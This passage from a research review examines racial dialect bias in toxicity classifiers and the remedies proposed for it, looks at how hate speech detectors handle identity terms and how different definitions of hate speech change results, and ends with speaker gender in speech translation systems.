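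Davidson and colleagues found similar gaps with simpler classifiers and five datasets. The classifier they trained on the 2017 dataset labeled 17.3% of AAE tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets as offensive. To check whether a few frequent words were responsible, they compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps shrank but remained, although several reversed. Among tweets with the "-a" spelling of the n-word, which is commonly used in a friendly way, the same classifier labeled 57.8% of AAE tweets and 64.5% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

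### Telling annotators about dialect

Sap and colleagues tested whether not knowing a tweet's dialect affects how people label it. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, with five judgements of each tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told that the author was probably Black or white, as inferred from the dialect. Each worker said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

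| Share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets | Tweet only | With likely dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could be offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to the worker | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to judge that a tweet could offend anyone, but only information about race made them significantly less likely to find it offensive themselves.

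The experiment shows that labels for the same tweets depend on what annotators know about the author, but it is weaker evidence that the new labels are right. The instructions for both groups with extra information said that certain words, such as the n-word and the suffix "-ass", are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. Some workers may have followed that hint without understanding the tweets any better. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues also raise. About three quarters of the workers were white, and the study had no separate judgements from AAE speakers to check the labels against. But the instructions were right about AAE, and annotators who don't know what they explained will misread some tweets.

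### Comparing the remedies

A developer who already has biased labels can try to keep the classifier from using dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov did this with adversarial training in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020). In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou and colleagues tested other automatic methods and compared them with correcting the labels. Halevy, Harris and colleagues instead added a separate classifier for AAE tweets in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021).

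| Remedy | Dataset | False positives on AAE | Overall performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial removal (Xia and colleagues) | 2018 | 20.9% → 17.7% | Accuracy 81.2% → 80.3% |
| Adversarial removal (Xia and colleagues) | 2017 | 38.3% → 42.6% | Accuracy 91.9% → 90.7% |
| Training against dialect (Zhou and colleagues) | 2018 | 16.8% → 16.1% | F1 92.3 → 92.3 |
| Training on the hardest third of the data (Zhou and colleagues) | 2018 | 16.8% → 13.7% | F1 92.3 → 92.6 |
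| Dialect-aware relabelling (Zhou and colleagues) | 2018 | 16.8% → 12.7% | F1 92.3 → 91.6 |
| Separate AAE classifier (Halevy and colleagues) | 2018 | 22.9% → 18.3% | Accuracy 94.3% → 94.3% |
| Separate AAE classifier (Halevy and colleagues) | 2017 | 30.8% → 26.2% | Accuracy 96.5% → 96.4% |

F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged tweets that are toxic with the share of toxic tweets that the classifier flags. The three papers used different base models, categories and thresholds for AAE, so only the change within a row is informative. The classifiers are also small by current standards. Large language models now used for moderation may wrongly flag AAE less often because they were trained on more of it, but they can acquire the same bias if developers tune them on the same kind of labels.

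### Where hiding dialect helped

In Xia and colleagues' version of adversarial training, an encoder $H$ represents a tweet $x$, a classifier $C$ predicts its toxicity label $y$, and an adversary $D$ tries to recognise AAE. After training the adversary for a while, they updated the other two parts to minimise

$$0.05\,L\big(C(H(x)),\,y\big) + 0.95\,L\big(D(H(x)),\,0.5\big),$$

where $L$ measures error. The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being AAE, so the encoder improves by hiding dialect.

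Hiding dialect can stop a classifier from treating dialect itself as evidence of abuse. In the 2018 dataset, it lowered false positives by about three percentage points and accuracy by one point. In a separate sample of about 20,000 AAE tweets, all of which the researchers assumed to be harmless, it lowered false positives from 16.4% to 14.3%. The ordinary classifier flagged a tweet in which a hungry person wrote "need dat shower and dem calories", but the new one did not. Apart from the word "hell", the tweet contains nothing objectionable, and the ordinary classifier was probably reacting to spellings such as "dat" and "dem".

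Hiding dialect can't help in the same way when a word is a greeting in one dialect and an insult in another, as in the earlier example, because the adversary penalises the encoder for keeping the information that distinguishes the two uses.

The method failed on the 2017 dataset, where false positives rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. Xia and colleagues point out that annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets there as toxic. The test set contained only 49 AAE tweets labeled harmless, so the increase amounts to about two tweets. (Sap and colleagues' figure of 46.3% comes from the same dataset and probably also rests on a few dozen tweets.) But the small test set can't fully explain the failure, because the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset also produced slightly more false positives on the separate sample of 20,000 tweets, rising from 23.7% to 24.3%. A classifier trained on almost no AAE labeled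 harmless has little chance to learn what harmless AAE looks like, whether or not it can detect dialect.

The removal was far from complete in either dataset, with the adversary's accuracy at recognising AAE falling by only 2 to 10 percentage points. When the researchers trained further to remove more, accuracy on toxicity dropped sharply. Because the experiment tested only partial removal, its modest benefit doesn't show that complete removal would do better.

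Zhou and colleagues tried another approach on the 2018 dataset. They first trained a simple model to predict toxicity using only a tweet's estimated dialect. Then they trained a much larger model, RoBERTa-large, in combination with the simple one. The simple model already supplied whatever dialect could predict, so training pushed the large model less toward learning it. After training, they used only the large model. False positives on AAE fell by less than one percentage point.

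A cruder method that ignored dialect did better. While training a classifier, the researchers recorded how confidently it gave each tweet the right label. They then trained a new classifier on only the third of the tweets with the lowest confidence. This removed easy tweets with obvious cues, such as AAE tweets labeled "toxic", which reduced the correlation between AAE and toxicity in the data from 0.41 to 0.29. False positives fell from 16.8% to 13.7% with no loss in overall performance.

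This is the best result for a group-blind method in the table, but it didn't reduce the gap between Black and white authors. Zhou and colleagues ran the classifiers on 12,000 tweets from the survey participants who had stated their race. The original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by Black authors and 7.2% by white authors, a ratio of 1.74. The classifier trained on the hardest tweets flagged fewer from both groups, 11.7% and 6.4%, but the ratio rose to 1.84.

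### Correcting the labels

In the same study, Zhou and colleagues used dialect to decide which labels were wrong. They gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, four examples of AAE sentences with white-aligned equivalents and asked it to translate the AAE tweets in the training data. If a tweet was labelled "toxic" but a classifier judged its translation harmless, they changed the label to "non-toxic". For instance, they relabelled a tweet calling someone a bad texter because the translation had the same meaning without "yo ass".

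Changing 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%, cut false positives on AAE by about a quarter, from 16.8% to 12.7%. On tweets by people who had stated their race, the new classifier flagged 10.6% for Black authors and 6.9% for white authors. The Black-to-white ratio of 1.53 was the lowest of any method in the study.

Overall performance fell by 0.7 points, but the test set contains the same kind of labelling errors as the training set. Some of the apparent loss may therefore be an improvement, and measuring how much would require better test labels.

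Relabelling beat the best automatic method by only one percentage point on AAE false positives. The stronger argument for it is that it helped on both measures, dialect and stated race, while the best automatic method helped on only one. It also worked even though many of the corrections were imperfect. The researchers checked 50 of the 954 changed labels and agreed, on average, with 84% of the changes, so about 150 of all the changes were doubtful if the sample is typical. Translation can remove an insult along with the dialect, which gives an abusive tweet a harmless label. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3 in this way outside an experiment and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts as annotators.

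Once in service, the relabelled classifier receives only the tweet, so nobody has to estimate the user's dialect or race. The classifier can still use dialect to interpret the words, because dialect has not been removed from the tweet or from the model's representations. A platform that adopted this approach would need people who know AAE when it prepared the data, but would not have to store guesses about its users' dialect or race.

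### Giving classifiers dialect information

Halevy and colleagues' system estimates dialect while in use. An ordinary classifier first checks each tweet and passes those it doesn't flag. For each flagged tweet, a dialect estimator calculates the probability that it is in African American English (AAE). If that probability is at least 60%, a second classifier makes the final decision. The researchers trained this second classifier on many unlabelled AAE tweets, so that it could learn the dialect, and then on AAE tweets with toxicity labels.

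The false-positive rate on AAE tweets fell by 4.6 percentage points in both datasets, with almost no change in accuracy. The evidence that this method works better than adversarial removal is weak, because the test sets had few AAE tweets labeled harmless, about 17 in the 2018 dataset and about 13 in the 2017 dataset. In the 2018 dataset, the improvement averages less than one tweet per run. In the 2017 dataset, a method that only discouraged an ordinary classifier from relying on particular words had a slightly lower false-positive rate, 24.6% compared with 26.2%.

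The second classifier also learned from the biased labels that had caused the problem. Halevy and colleagues conclude that researchers need to relabel the data or build new datasets, because methods like theirs can't fully correct for biased labels.

Spliethöver and colleagues used dialect only during training. Their model has a shared encoder and six classifiers. Five predict whether a post is offensive, intentionally offensive, lewd, directed at a group, or written by a member of that group. The sixth recognises African American English. Training alternates between the six tasks, and each task updates the shared encoder. After training, the model runs only the classifier it needs, so it doesn't have to estimate a post's dialect.

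Spliethöver and colleagues used almost the same architecture as Xia and colleagues, but trained the encoder to make dialect easy to recognise rather than hard. The hope is that a model that represents AAE well can tell that "random-ass bar" is ordinary AAE for a bar of no particular importance, not a lewd remark.

They report that adding the dialect task made performance on AAE and other texts more equal and also helped with texts in other varieties. The full model beat the best earlier system on four of the five judgements. They define fairness as equal classification performance, so their result isn't directly comparable with the false-positive rates in the table. The study also shares two weaknesses with the others, because it used an automatic classifier to label dialect and counted agreement with the annotators as success even where they might have misread the AAE.

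### Would an exception for AAE let abuse through?

A platform that is more lenient towards AAE may miss abuse written in AAE, and people may imitate the dialect to avoid moderation. Halevy and colleagues' system is particularly open to this objection because its second classifier examines only tweets that the first has flagged, so it can remove a flag from an AAE tweet but never add one.

In a test on hate speech alone, the system missed 79.5% of the AAE tweets that annotators had called hateful, while an ordinary classifier missed 52.4%. False positives on AAE fell from 3.5% to 0.8%. The test included only about 50 hateful AAE tweets, and Halevy and colleagues note that the datasets they combined defined hate inconsistently. They generally treat a higher miss rate on AAE as a good sign, since many of the toxic labels are wrong.

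The researchers' own error analysis partly supports this view. From a run on a broader set of toxic tweets, they examined ten that the system had classified as AAE and not flagged, although annotators had judged them toxic. The researchers thought five were not toxic and couldn't decide about two. The other three were toxic, but none was in AAE; the dialect estimator had misclassified them. In two of those three cases, the ordinary classifier had correctly flagged the tweet and the AAE classifier had overruled it. Both tweets were abusive towards Black people, and one told its target to commit suicide.

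So the exception let through abuse that the ordinary classifier would have caught, exposing some of the people it was meant to help. Halevy and colleagues observe that a stricter threshold of 80% for AAE would have kept the misclassified tweets from reaching the second classifier. A platform could also send such tweets to a moderator who knows AAE, so that a guess about dialect never clears a tweet by itself.

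Even a perfect dialect estimator would not settle every case. Davidson and colleagues ask what a platform should do when a white user directs the "-a" spelling of the n-word at a Black user. The word and the grammar around it may be the same as in a friendly exchange between two Black users. The answer depends on who is speaking to whom and how they know each other, and dialect reveals little about either. Identity terms such as "gay" pose a similar problem, since they also lead classifiers to flag harmless posts.

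### When the classifier filters a language model

A biased classifier can also affect what a language model can write. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods of reducing toxic output to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One method trained the model further on text labelled non-toxic, two steered it away from toxic words as it wrote, and one generated ten candidate texts and kept the least toxic. All four rely on labelled comments in which AAE and mentions of minorities are linked to toxicity, so they push the model away from both. The researchers measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Before treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on harmless AAE tweets as on white-aligned versions of the same tweets. Under the strongest setting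 of one steering method, it was almost 400 times as high. Paid workers who compared continuations of the two kinds of tweet found the treated models less toxic than plain GPT-2. But when the opening was in AAE, quality suffered more and every treated model tended to change the subject. GPT-2 is much weaker than current models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But developers who use a biased classifier to select training text today would still discard some of the harmless AAE from which a model could learn the dialect.

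## Can hate speech be detected without knowing which group it targets?

Swearing at a bus driver is abuse, but it becomes hate speech only if it attacks the driver's race, religion or some other protected characteristic. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) adopts the United Nations' definition, which covers attacks on people "on the basis of who they are". Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) broke 20 definitions into 14 elements in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*. Every definition mentioned a target, and almost all tied the attack to a characteristic that the target has or seems to have. They argue that a definition without that tie describes offensive language instead.

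A detector therefore has to establish both that a text attacks someone and that the attack is about the person's group. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) compared hate speech definitions from international organisations with the policies of platforms such as YouTube and TikTok, and found that all of them combine these two conditions.

### What masking takes away

The sentences below differ in small ways that change the right answer. The last column shows what a detector receives after masking.

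| Sentence | Hateful? | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay people make me sick. Get rid of them all." | Yes | "[group] make me sick. Get rid of them all." |
| "Wasps make me sick. Get rid of them all." | No | Unchanged |
| "Gay people make great neighbours." | No | "[group] make great neighbours." |
| "Women should not be allowed to vote." | Yes | "[group] should not be allowed to vote." |
| "Children should not be allowed to vote." | No | "[group] should not be allowed to vote." |

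In the earlier example about vermin, replacing the term with a placeholder loses less information than deleting it, because the placeholder still shows that the first sentence is about people and not wasps.

But the placeholder hides which people the sentence is about, and the two sentences about voting become identical. Age is a protected characteristic in some definitions, so "children" could well be on the developer's list. Any detector must give identical sentences the same answer, so it will be wrong about one of the two.

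Pairs like this also occur in research data. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) describes a dataset called Dynamic, whose annotators wrote texts to fool hate-speech classifiers. They also made small changes to existing texts, such as swapping one identity term for another, so that the right label flipped.

Some hate speech contains no identity term. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) quote a sentence claiming that people's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. Masking a list of identity terms would not change it. A detector would still need to know about groups, because the sentence is racist only if "melanin" stands for race.

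### When the identity term itself sets off the alarm

Giving a detector the identity term creates the opposite risk, that it may learn to treat the term itself as evidence of abuse. As with African American English, the way researchers collect abusive posts skews the training data. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear far more often in those posts than in ordinary text. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues measured this bias in toxicity classifiers that flagged innocuous sentences containing words like "gay".

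Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tested how far the problem extends to news. They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and picked out 25 group words that a simpler classifier had treated as strong signs of hate. They then ran BERT on 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing those words. They assumed the articles were harmless except where they quoted someone, yet BERT flagged 22% of them. One sentence it wrongly flagged was reporting on ethnic hatred among black Africans.

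More recent detectors also react strongly to these words. For *HateBench* (2025), Shen, Wu and colleagues had six language models write positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups, and labelled the 7,838 usable results by hand. They then replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much each detector's score changed. "Gay" had the largest effect on the scores of all three detectors they tested this way, including Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. This doesn't prove the detectors were wrong, because the target should matter when a text attacks gay people.

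Perspective was least accurate on texts about gay people, with an F1 score (averaged over hateful and harmless texts) of 0.667, compared with 0.933 for texts about Christians. On comments written by humans, it scored higher on those about gay people (0.804) than on those about straight people (0.757), so its accuracy depends on the kind of text as well as the group.

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, a replication by Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful but wrongly flagged another 508. In one of the wrongly flagged texts, the speaker calls gay people awesome and is glad to be gay.

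These counts don't fit the data. They add up to 595 flagged texts, but the original study generated only 324 texts per group, including refusals. The replication's collection has 314 usable texts about gay people, about 175 of them harmless. Neither collection could produce 508 false positives. The study also used a collection of human-written comments, but Becker and colleagues don't say whether the counts come from it or how many harmless texts they tested, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from them.

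Becker and colleagues attribute the problem to the thresholds above which they counted a text as hateful. For each detector, they had chosen the threshold with the best overall F1 score, and the problem disappeared when they repeated the analysis with the original study's results. A threshold that works well on average can be far too low for texts about gay people if the word "gay" raises the score by itself. The result shows that thresholds need to be chosen carefully, but it can't be used to estimate how often Perspective makes this mistake.

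### Balancing, deleting or penalising

Dixon and colleagues balanced the training data by adding harmless examples that contained the identity terms. Suppose 8% of all training posts are hateful, but 40 of the 100 posts containing "gay" are. Adding 400 harmless posts with the word brings its share down to 40 in 500, or 8%, so the word alone no longer predicts that a post is hateful. The classifier can still learn that "gay" together with "get rid of them all" is hateful. But the added posts have to resemble the posts the classifier will be used on. If they all come from an encyclopaedia, the classifier may learn that "gay" is harmless in encyclopaedic prose and still flag it in casual conversation.

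Kennedy and colleagues compared two other remedies. The simpler one deleted the 25 group words from both the training and the test data. The other kept the words but penalised the classifier for relying on them. During training, it minimised

$$L = L' + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w)^2, \qquad \phi(w) = E\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big].$$

Here $L'$ is the ordinary training error, and the sum runs over the group words in a text. The classifier gives text $x$ a higher score $s(x)$ the more hateful it rates the text, and $x \setminus w$ is the same text with the word $w$ blanked out. The researchers find $\phi(w)$ by using a language model to repeatedly replace the words around $w$ with other plausible ones, then averaging the effect of blanking out $w$ over all these versions. $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

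The penalty therefore pushes a group word's average effect towards zero, but the word can still raise the score in some contexts and lower it in others. In the terms of the earlier example about two dialects, the penalty suppresses the word's main effect but allows the word to interact with the rest of the sentence.

The table gives averages over ten training runs on the Gab data. The false-positive rates for Gab are approximate because they are calculated here from the average precision and recall that Kennedy and colleagues report.

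| Method | False positives, news articles | False positives, Gab posts | Hateful Gab posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2% | 9% | 33.2% |
| Group words deleted | 10.2% | 9% | 39.9% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 16.8% | 9% | 31.0% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 9.9% | 12% | 30.6% |

Deleting the words cut false positives on news by more than half but didn't reduce them on Gab, where a moderator would have used the classifier. It also made the classifier miss about 25 more of the 372 hateful posts in the test. The strong penalty did as well on news and missed fewer hateful posts, but it wrongly flagged more of the harmless posts on Gab. Only the weak penalty improved on ordinary BERT on two of the three measures while leaving the third almost unchanged.

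In a second experiment, Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and deleted ten group words. The share of hateful sentences the classifier missed went from 45.6% to 43.0%, a small improvement compared with the variation between runs. The strong penalty left that share unchanged but lowered false positives on news from 7.7% to 4.6%, while deletion lowered them only to 7.5%. So deletion doesn't always make a classifier miss more hate, but it didn't beat the strong penalty on news articles in either dataset.

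The penalty needs a list of group words, so it has no direct effect on hate speech that avoids them. Kennedy and colleagues also point to a post in which someone repeats Donald Trump's insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa and says Trump was only telling the truth. Recognising this as prejudice requires connecting two sentences and some knowledge of the places, which a classifier can't learn from a change in the weight of a few words.

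### Protecting one group and failing another

As in medicine, a good average can hide a failure for one group. If a test contains equal numbers of attacks on seven groups, a detector that catches every attack on six of them and none on the seventh still catches 86% of the attacks.

HateCheck, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, exposes such failures. Paschalides and colleagues describe it as having 29 kinds of test, such as threats, negated hate and replies that condemn hate speech, and covering seven target groups. Many of its 3,728 cases come from shared templates, so a developer can compare how a detector handles the same sentence about different groups. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the research models in the original study performed unequally across groups that included women, disabled people and immigrants. Perspective had fewer problems and no systematic bias against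 any group, but it performed poorly on negation, reclaimed slurs and replies that condemned hate.

The best current models make few errors on HateCheck. Paschalides and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scores about 0.98, where 1 is perfect. But HateCheck has been public for years, and developers may have trained on it. Shen and colleagues raise that suspicion about OpenAI's moderation service, which scored 0.999. On a dataset of real comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.68, perhaps partly because people disagree more about such comments than about constructed examples.

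Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation services that companies sell to websites. The table shows results for four of these services on two datasets. HateXplain consists of short posts from Twitter and Gab in which the hate is mostly explicit. ToxiGen consists of machine-written sentences, many of which attack a group without using slurs.

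| Service | HateXplain: false positives | HateXplain: false negatives | ToxiGen: false positives | ToxiGen: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

All four services wrongly flagged many harmless posts in HateXplain, and three of them missed more than half of the hate in ToxiGen. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the services often rely on identity terms such as "black". That would explain why they flag replies that defend a group and miss attacks in coded language.

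Some of the missed hate speech is also due to the thresholds. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences, but when a randomly chosen hateful sentence was compared with a randomly chosen harmless one, it scored the hateful one higher 83% of the time. It had therefore detected much of the difference, and a lower threshold would have caught more hate but also flagged more harmless sentences.

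Google's service performed worst on sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 sentences in that test were harmless, but the service flagged 385 of them, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It caught most of the antisemitism only because it flagged nearly every sentence that mentioned Jewish people. Most services made the opposite error with disabled people, often missing hate speech against them. These results are two years old, and OpenAI, whose service was the fifth in the study, has since replaced its model.

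### Asking about the target directly

Several systems from 2026 directly ask a language model whether a text targets a group. In *xList-Hate*, the model answers ten yes-or-no questions in separate prompts, so that one answer can't influence the next. The first question is whether the text targets someone because of a protected characteristic, and the second is whether it is hostile towards them. Others cover slurs, dehumanising language and calls for violence, and one is whether the writer endorses the message or is only quoting it.

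A decision tree, a short series of if-then rules learned from labelled examples, turns the ten answers into a verdict. A moderator can see that the system flagged a post because, for example, it targeted a religion and called for exclusion. Girón and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers usually did better on text resembling their training data, while the checklist lost less accuracy on other datasets. The drawback is that every post requires ten calls to a language model.

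Paschalides and colleagues tested a simpler version, with fixed rules, on ten models. For three of their four datasets, they had the models answer separately whether a text targeted people for their identity and whether it was abusive. A text was classified as hateful if both answers were yes. For comparison, the models also judged the same texts in one step, using the same definition.

Splitting the question significantly improved performance in 20% of the comparisons and significantly reduced it in about 37%. A small model called Decider fell from 0.73 to 0.39 on HateCheck, while GPT-6 Sol stayed at 0.98. One likely reason for the losses is that the model has to get both answers right. If it correctly answers yes to each question for 90% of hateful texts, and its mistakes on the two questions are unrelated, it will answer yes to both for only 81%.

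Asking separate questions can also obscure the connection between the group and the insult. "Only an idiot would hate Muslims" mentions a religious group but insults bigots. For HateCheck, Paschalides and colleagues therefore required both answers to concern the same target. A model that answers the questions one at a time may still get this wrong.

Liartis and colleagues combine two checks, either of which can flag a text. The first looks for words from a list of derogatory terms in English, French or Greek, then uses a language model to judge whether the writer is using the word offensively. This matters for words such as the Greek *αδελφή*, which means "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur for gay men. The second tests whether the text attacks people for their identity, whatever words it uses. In a human evaluation, the combination outperformed language models without the list. However,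 the system has only the text, so it must judge from the wording whether a writer is reclaiming a slur.

### Do majority groups count as targets?

A question about protected groups is useful only if the developer has decided which groups to protect. The Dynamic dataset does not count attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual as hate speech. *HateBench* includes all three groups as possible targets, and the dataset of YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments covers hostility based on any innate characteristic. "White people are disgusting" is therefore hate speech in these two datasets but not in the Dynamic dataset.

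A detector can classify a sentence with a placeholder, such as "[racial group] are disgusting", if the definition of hate speech covers every racial group equally. If the definition covers only some racial groups, the detector also needs information about which group the writer meant.

Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech as a form of discrimination that contributes to denying people equal opportunities and rights, which suggests a reason to exclude dominant groups. An insult to a group that holds most of the power is less likely to have that effect, even if it is just as rude. A platform can still remove such an insult under its general abuse rules.

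Melis and colleagues recommend against using protected groups to define hate speech. Which groups are protected depends on law and culture, so a definition that uses the term needs a second definition to explain it. They prefer to define hate speech by the act, an attack on people for characteristics attributed to their group. A developer can add a list of characteristics such as race and religion, but the list doesn't determine what hate speech is. This approach is easier to apply consistently, though it gives no extra weight to a group's history of persecution.

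A mismatch between definitions can look like a technical failure. In Becker and colleagues' new collection, an automated judge labelled 55% of the texts about non-Hispanic white people hateful, the highest share for any group. A detector that followed Dynamic's definition would leave many of those texts unflagged, and the benchmark would count each as a miss. Paschalides and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one dataset lost up to 54 points when tested on another, although differences in language and in how the texts were collected also contributed.

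Telling a model which definition to use doesn't reliably solve this. When Paschalides and colleagues added a dataset's definition to the instructions, up to 28% of a model's answers changed. Agreement with the dataset's labels significantly improved in 29% of the comparisons and significantly worsened in another 29%.

Excluding majority groups from protection also requires information that the text may not contain. Christians are a majority in Brazil and a small minority in Pakistan, so a platform that operates in both countries can't use the word "Christians" alone to decide whether to protect them. It would need to know where the writer and intended readers live.

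## Why does a translation system need to know a person's gender?

A moderation filter can leave a text unchanged, but a translation system has to choose a wording. Like "I went" in the earlier example, "I was born in Lyon" has two French versions. A man writes *je suis né à Lyon* and a woman writes *je suis née à Lyon*. These sound the same, but the Italian forms, *sono nato* for a man and *sono nata* for a woman, sound different.

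In languages with grammatical gender, nouns fall into classes such as masculine and feminine, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms have to match them. Words that refer to a person usually follow that person's gender. English marks gender mainly in pronouns such as "she".

An English sentence may state a person's gender, as in "She is a doctor". "I am a teacher" doesn't state the speaker's gender, but the speaker's voice may suggest it, or the speaker can state it separately. In "There is a doctor", neither the words nor the voice give any clue to the doctor's gender. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (Bansal, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) uses these three cases to separate different kinds of error.

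A translation system without information about a person's gender usually chooses the masculine form. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) examined words that can describe a speaker in a large collection of translated TED talks. On average, the masculine form accounted for 68% to 71% of a word's occurrences. With no other information, a system makes the fewest errors by always choosing the masculine, rather than choosing it 70% of the time, so a moderate imbalance in the data can become a near-total one in the translations.

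### Three systems that translate speech

Speech translation systems traditionally transcribe speech and then translate the transcript, which discards the voice before translation begins. *Gender in Danger* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test called MuST-SHE to examine whether systems that work directly from audio could use the voice to supply missing gender information. The traditional design is still in use, and *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), which compared 22 systems, found it the most reliable overall, although the newest direct systems matched or beat it in some settings.

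The clearest evidence that a translator needs information about gender comes from *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025), which studied three systems that translate English speech directly into Spanish, French or Italian text. One has a traditional encoder-decoder design, in which an encoder turns the audio into representations and a decoder writes the translation from them. The other two, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot, connect a speech encoder to a text-translation model through an adapter, which compresses the audio representations and converts them into a form the text model can use.

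The researchers trained probes on about 5,000 audio clips to predict a speaker's gender from each system's representations. The gender labels came from the pronouns the speakers used for themselves. They then tested the probes and the translations on first-person sentences from MuST-SHE, where the voice is the only clue to the speaker's gender. Each language had between 551 and 595 clips, split about equally between women and men.

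| System | Probe score | Correct gender, women's words | Correct gender, men's words | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 94.6 | 78.5% | 92.3% | 74.8 |
| ZeroSwot | 61.4 | 50.7% | 74.9% | 83.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 54.0 | 14.3% | 90.3% | 80.4 |

All the figures are averages over the three languages. The probe score is an F1 score out of 100, and guessing would give about 50. Translation quality is an automatic score called COMET, on which higher is better. (The paper's text gives 87.6% for men's words in the encoder-decoder system, but its figures for the three languages average 92.3%.)

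The system with the worst overall translation quality was the most accurate at gender. Another system, SeamlessM4T, had almost no information about the speaker's gender in its representations after the adapter, and it used the masculine form for about six of every seven words that women said about themselves.

A system can also become more accurate on women's words by using the feminine more often for everybody. To correct for this, one can subtract the share of men's words that a system made feminine from the share of women's words that it made feminine. The difference is about 71 percentage points for the encoder-decoder system, 26 for ZeroSwot and 5 for SeamlessM4T. The systems still rank in the same order, so the encoder-decoder system responded much more than the others to who was speaking.

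The adapters seem to have removed the information by accident. Before the adapter, the probe scored 89.6 on ZeroSwot and 68.5 on SeamlessM4T. ZeroSwot's adapter is trained to make the representation of speech match that of the same words as text. Text contains no information about the speaker's voice, so this training does not reward the adapter for preserving it.

Across the three systems and three languages, the probe score and overall accuracy on gender were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.99). This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the nine points come from only three systems, and each system's results for the three languages lie close together, so there are effectively three observations. The systems also differ in their training data and design, either of which could affect both measures. Nobody tested whether erasing gender from the encoder-decoder system would lower its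 accuracy on women's words. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove cause.

The accuracy figures leave out words that a system translated unexpectedly, which made up 32% to 42% of the total. One of the researchers checked these words by hand for Italian, and including them changed accuracy by less than three points.

Even a system that has the information doesn't always use it. In 104 cases, the probe correctly identified the speaker as a woman from the encoder-decoder system's representations, but the translation was masculine. The reverse happened to men only 10 times. When one woman described herself as a researcher, a professor and a new parent, the Italian translation had the feminine *ricercatrice* for "researcher" but the masculine *professore* for "professor". Fucci and colleagues suggest that stereotypes about professions sometimes override the cues in the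 speaker's voice.

### Does the voice cause the choice?

Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's output in the same encoder-decoder system with zeros, so that the decoder had no audio and could predict each word only from the translation so far. The masculine form then received 74% to 81% of the probability on average, depending on the language. In one example, the Italian translation of a speaker's "become" could be *diventato* (masculine) or *diventata* (feminine). The decoder gave the masculine form a probability of 85% without the audio and the feminine form 99% with it.

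They also masked small parts of the recording to find which ones affected the choice between the two forms. Masking at most 20% of the most influential parts reversed the gender in 37% to 47% of examples. It reversed 52% to 67% of feminine translations, depending on the language, but only 19% to 25% of masculine ones, as one would expect if the system defaults to the masculine when it lacks evidence.

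The word that most influenced the system's choice of gendered forms was often "I". In speech, "I" can indicate which form to use, as "she" does in text, because the system can connect the word to the speaker's voice. The resonances of the vocal tract mattered more than pitch, so changing only the pitch would probably not hide a speaker's gender from the system.

Masking a recording removes more than gender, but it still gives better evidence of cause than a correlation between different systems. Bansal and colleagues provide another kind of causal evidence by changing a single system. They began with a speech translator trained on about 75,000 hours of audio. The example translations it learned from came from Microsoft's text-translation service and were mostly masculine. They selected two million clips containing words such as "I" and "my" and had GPT-4 write a masculine and a feminine version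 of each translation. Then they trained the system further on the versions that matched the speakers' recorded gender.

They also added a training term that rewarded the encoder for making the speaker's gender easy to predict, which is the opposite of adversarial removal.

| Correct gender, words about the speaker | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, women | 10.1% | 87.1% |
| Spanish, men | 98.6% | 96.9% |
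| Italian, women | 8.8% | 84.7% |
| Italian, men | 96.6% | 96.1% |

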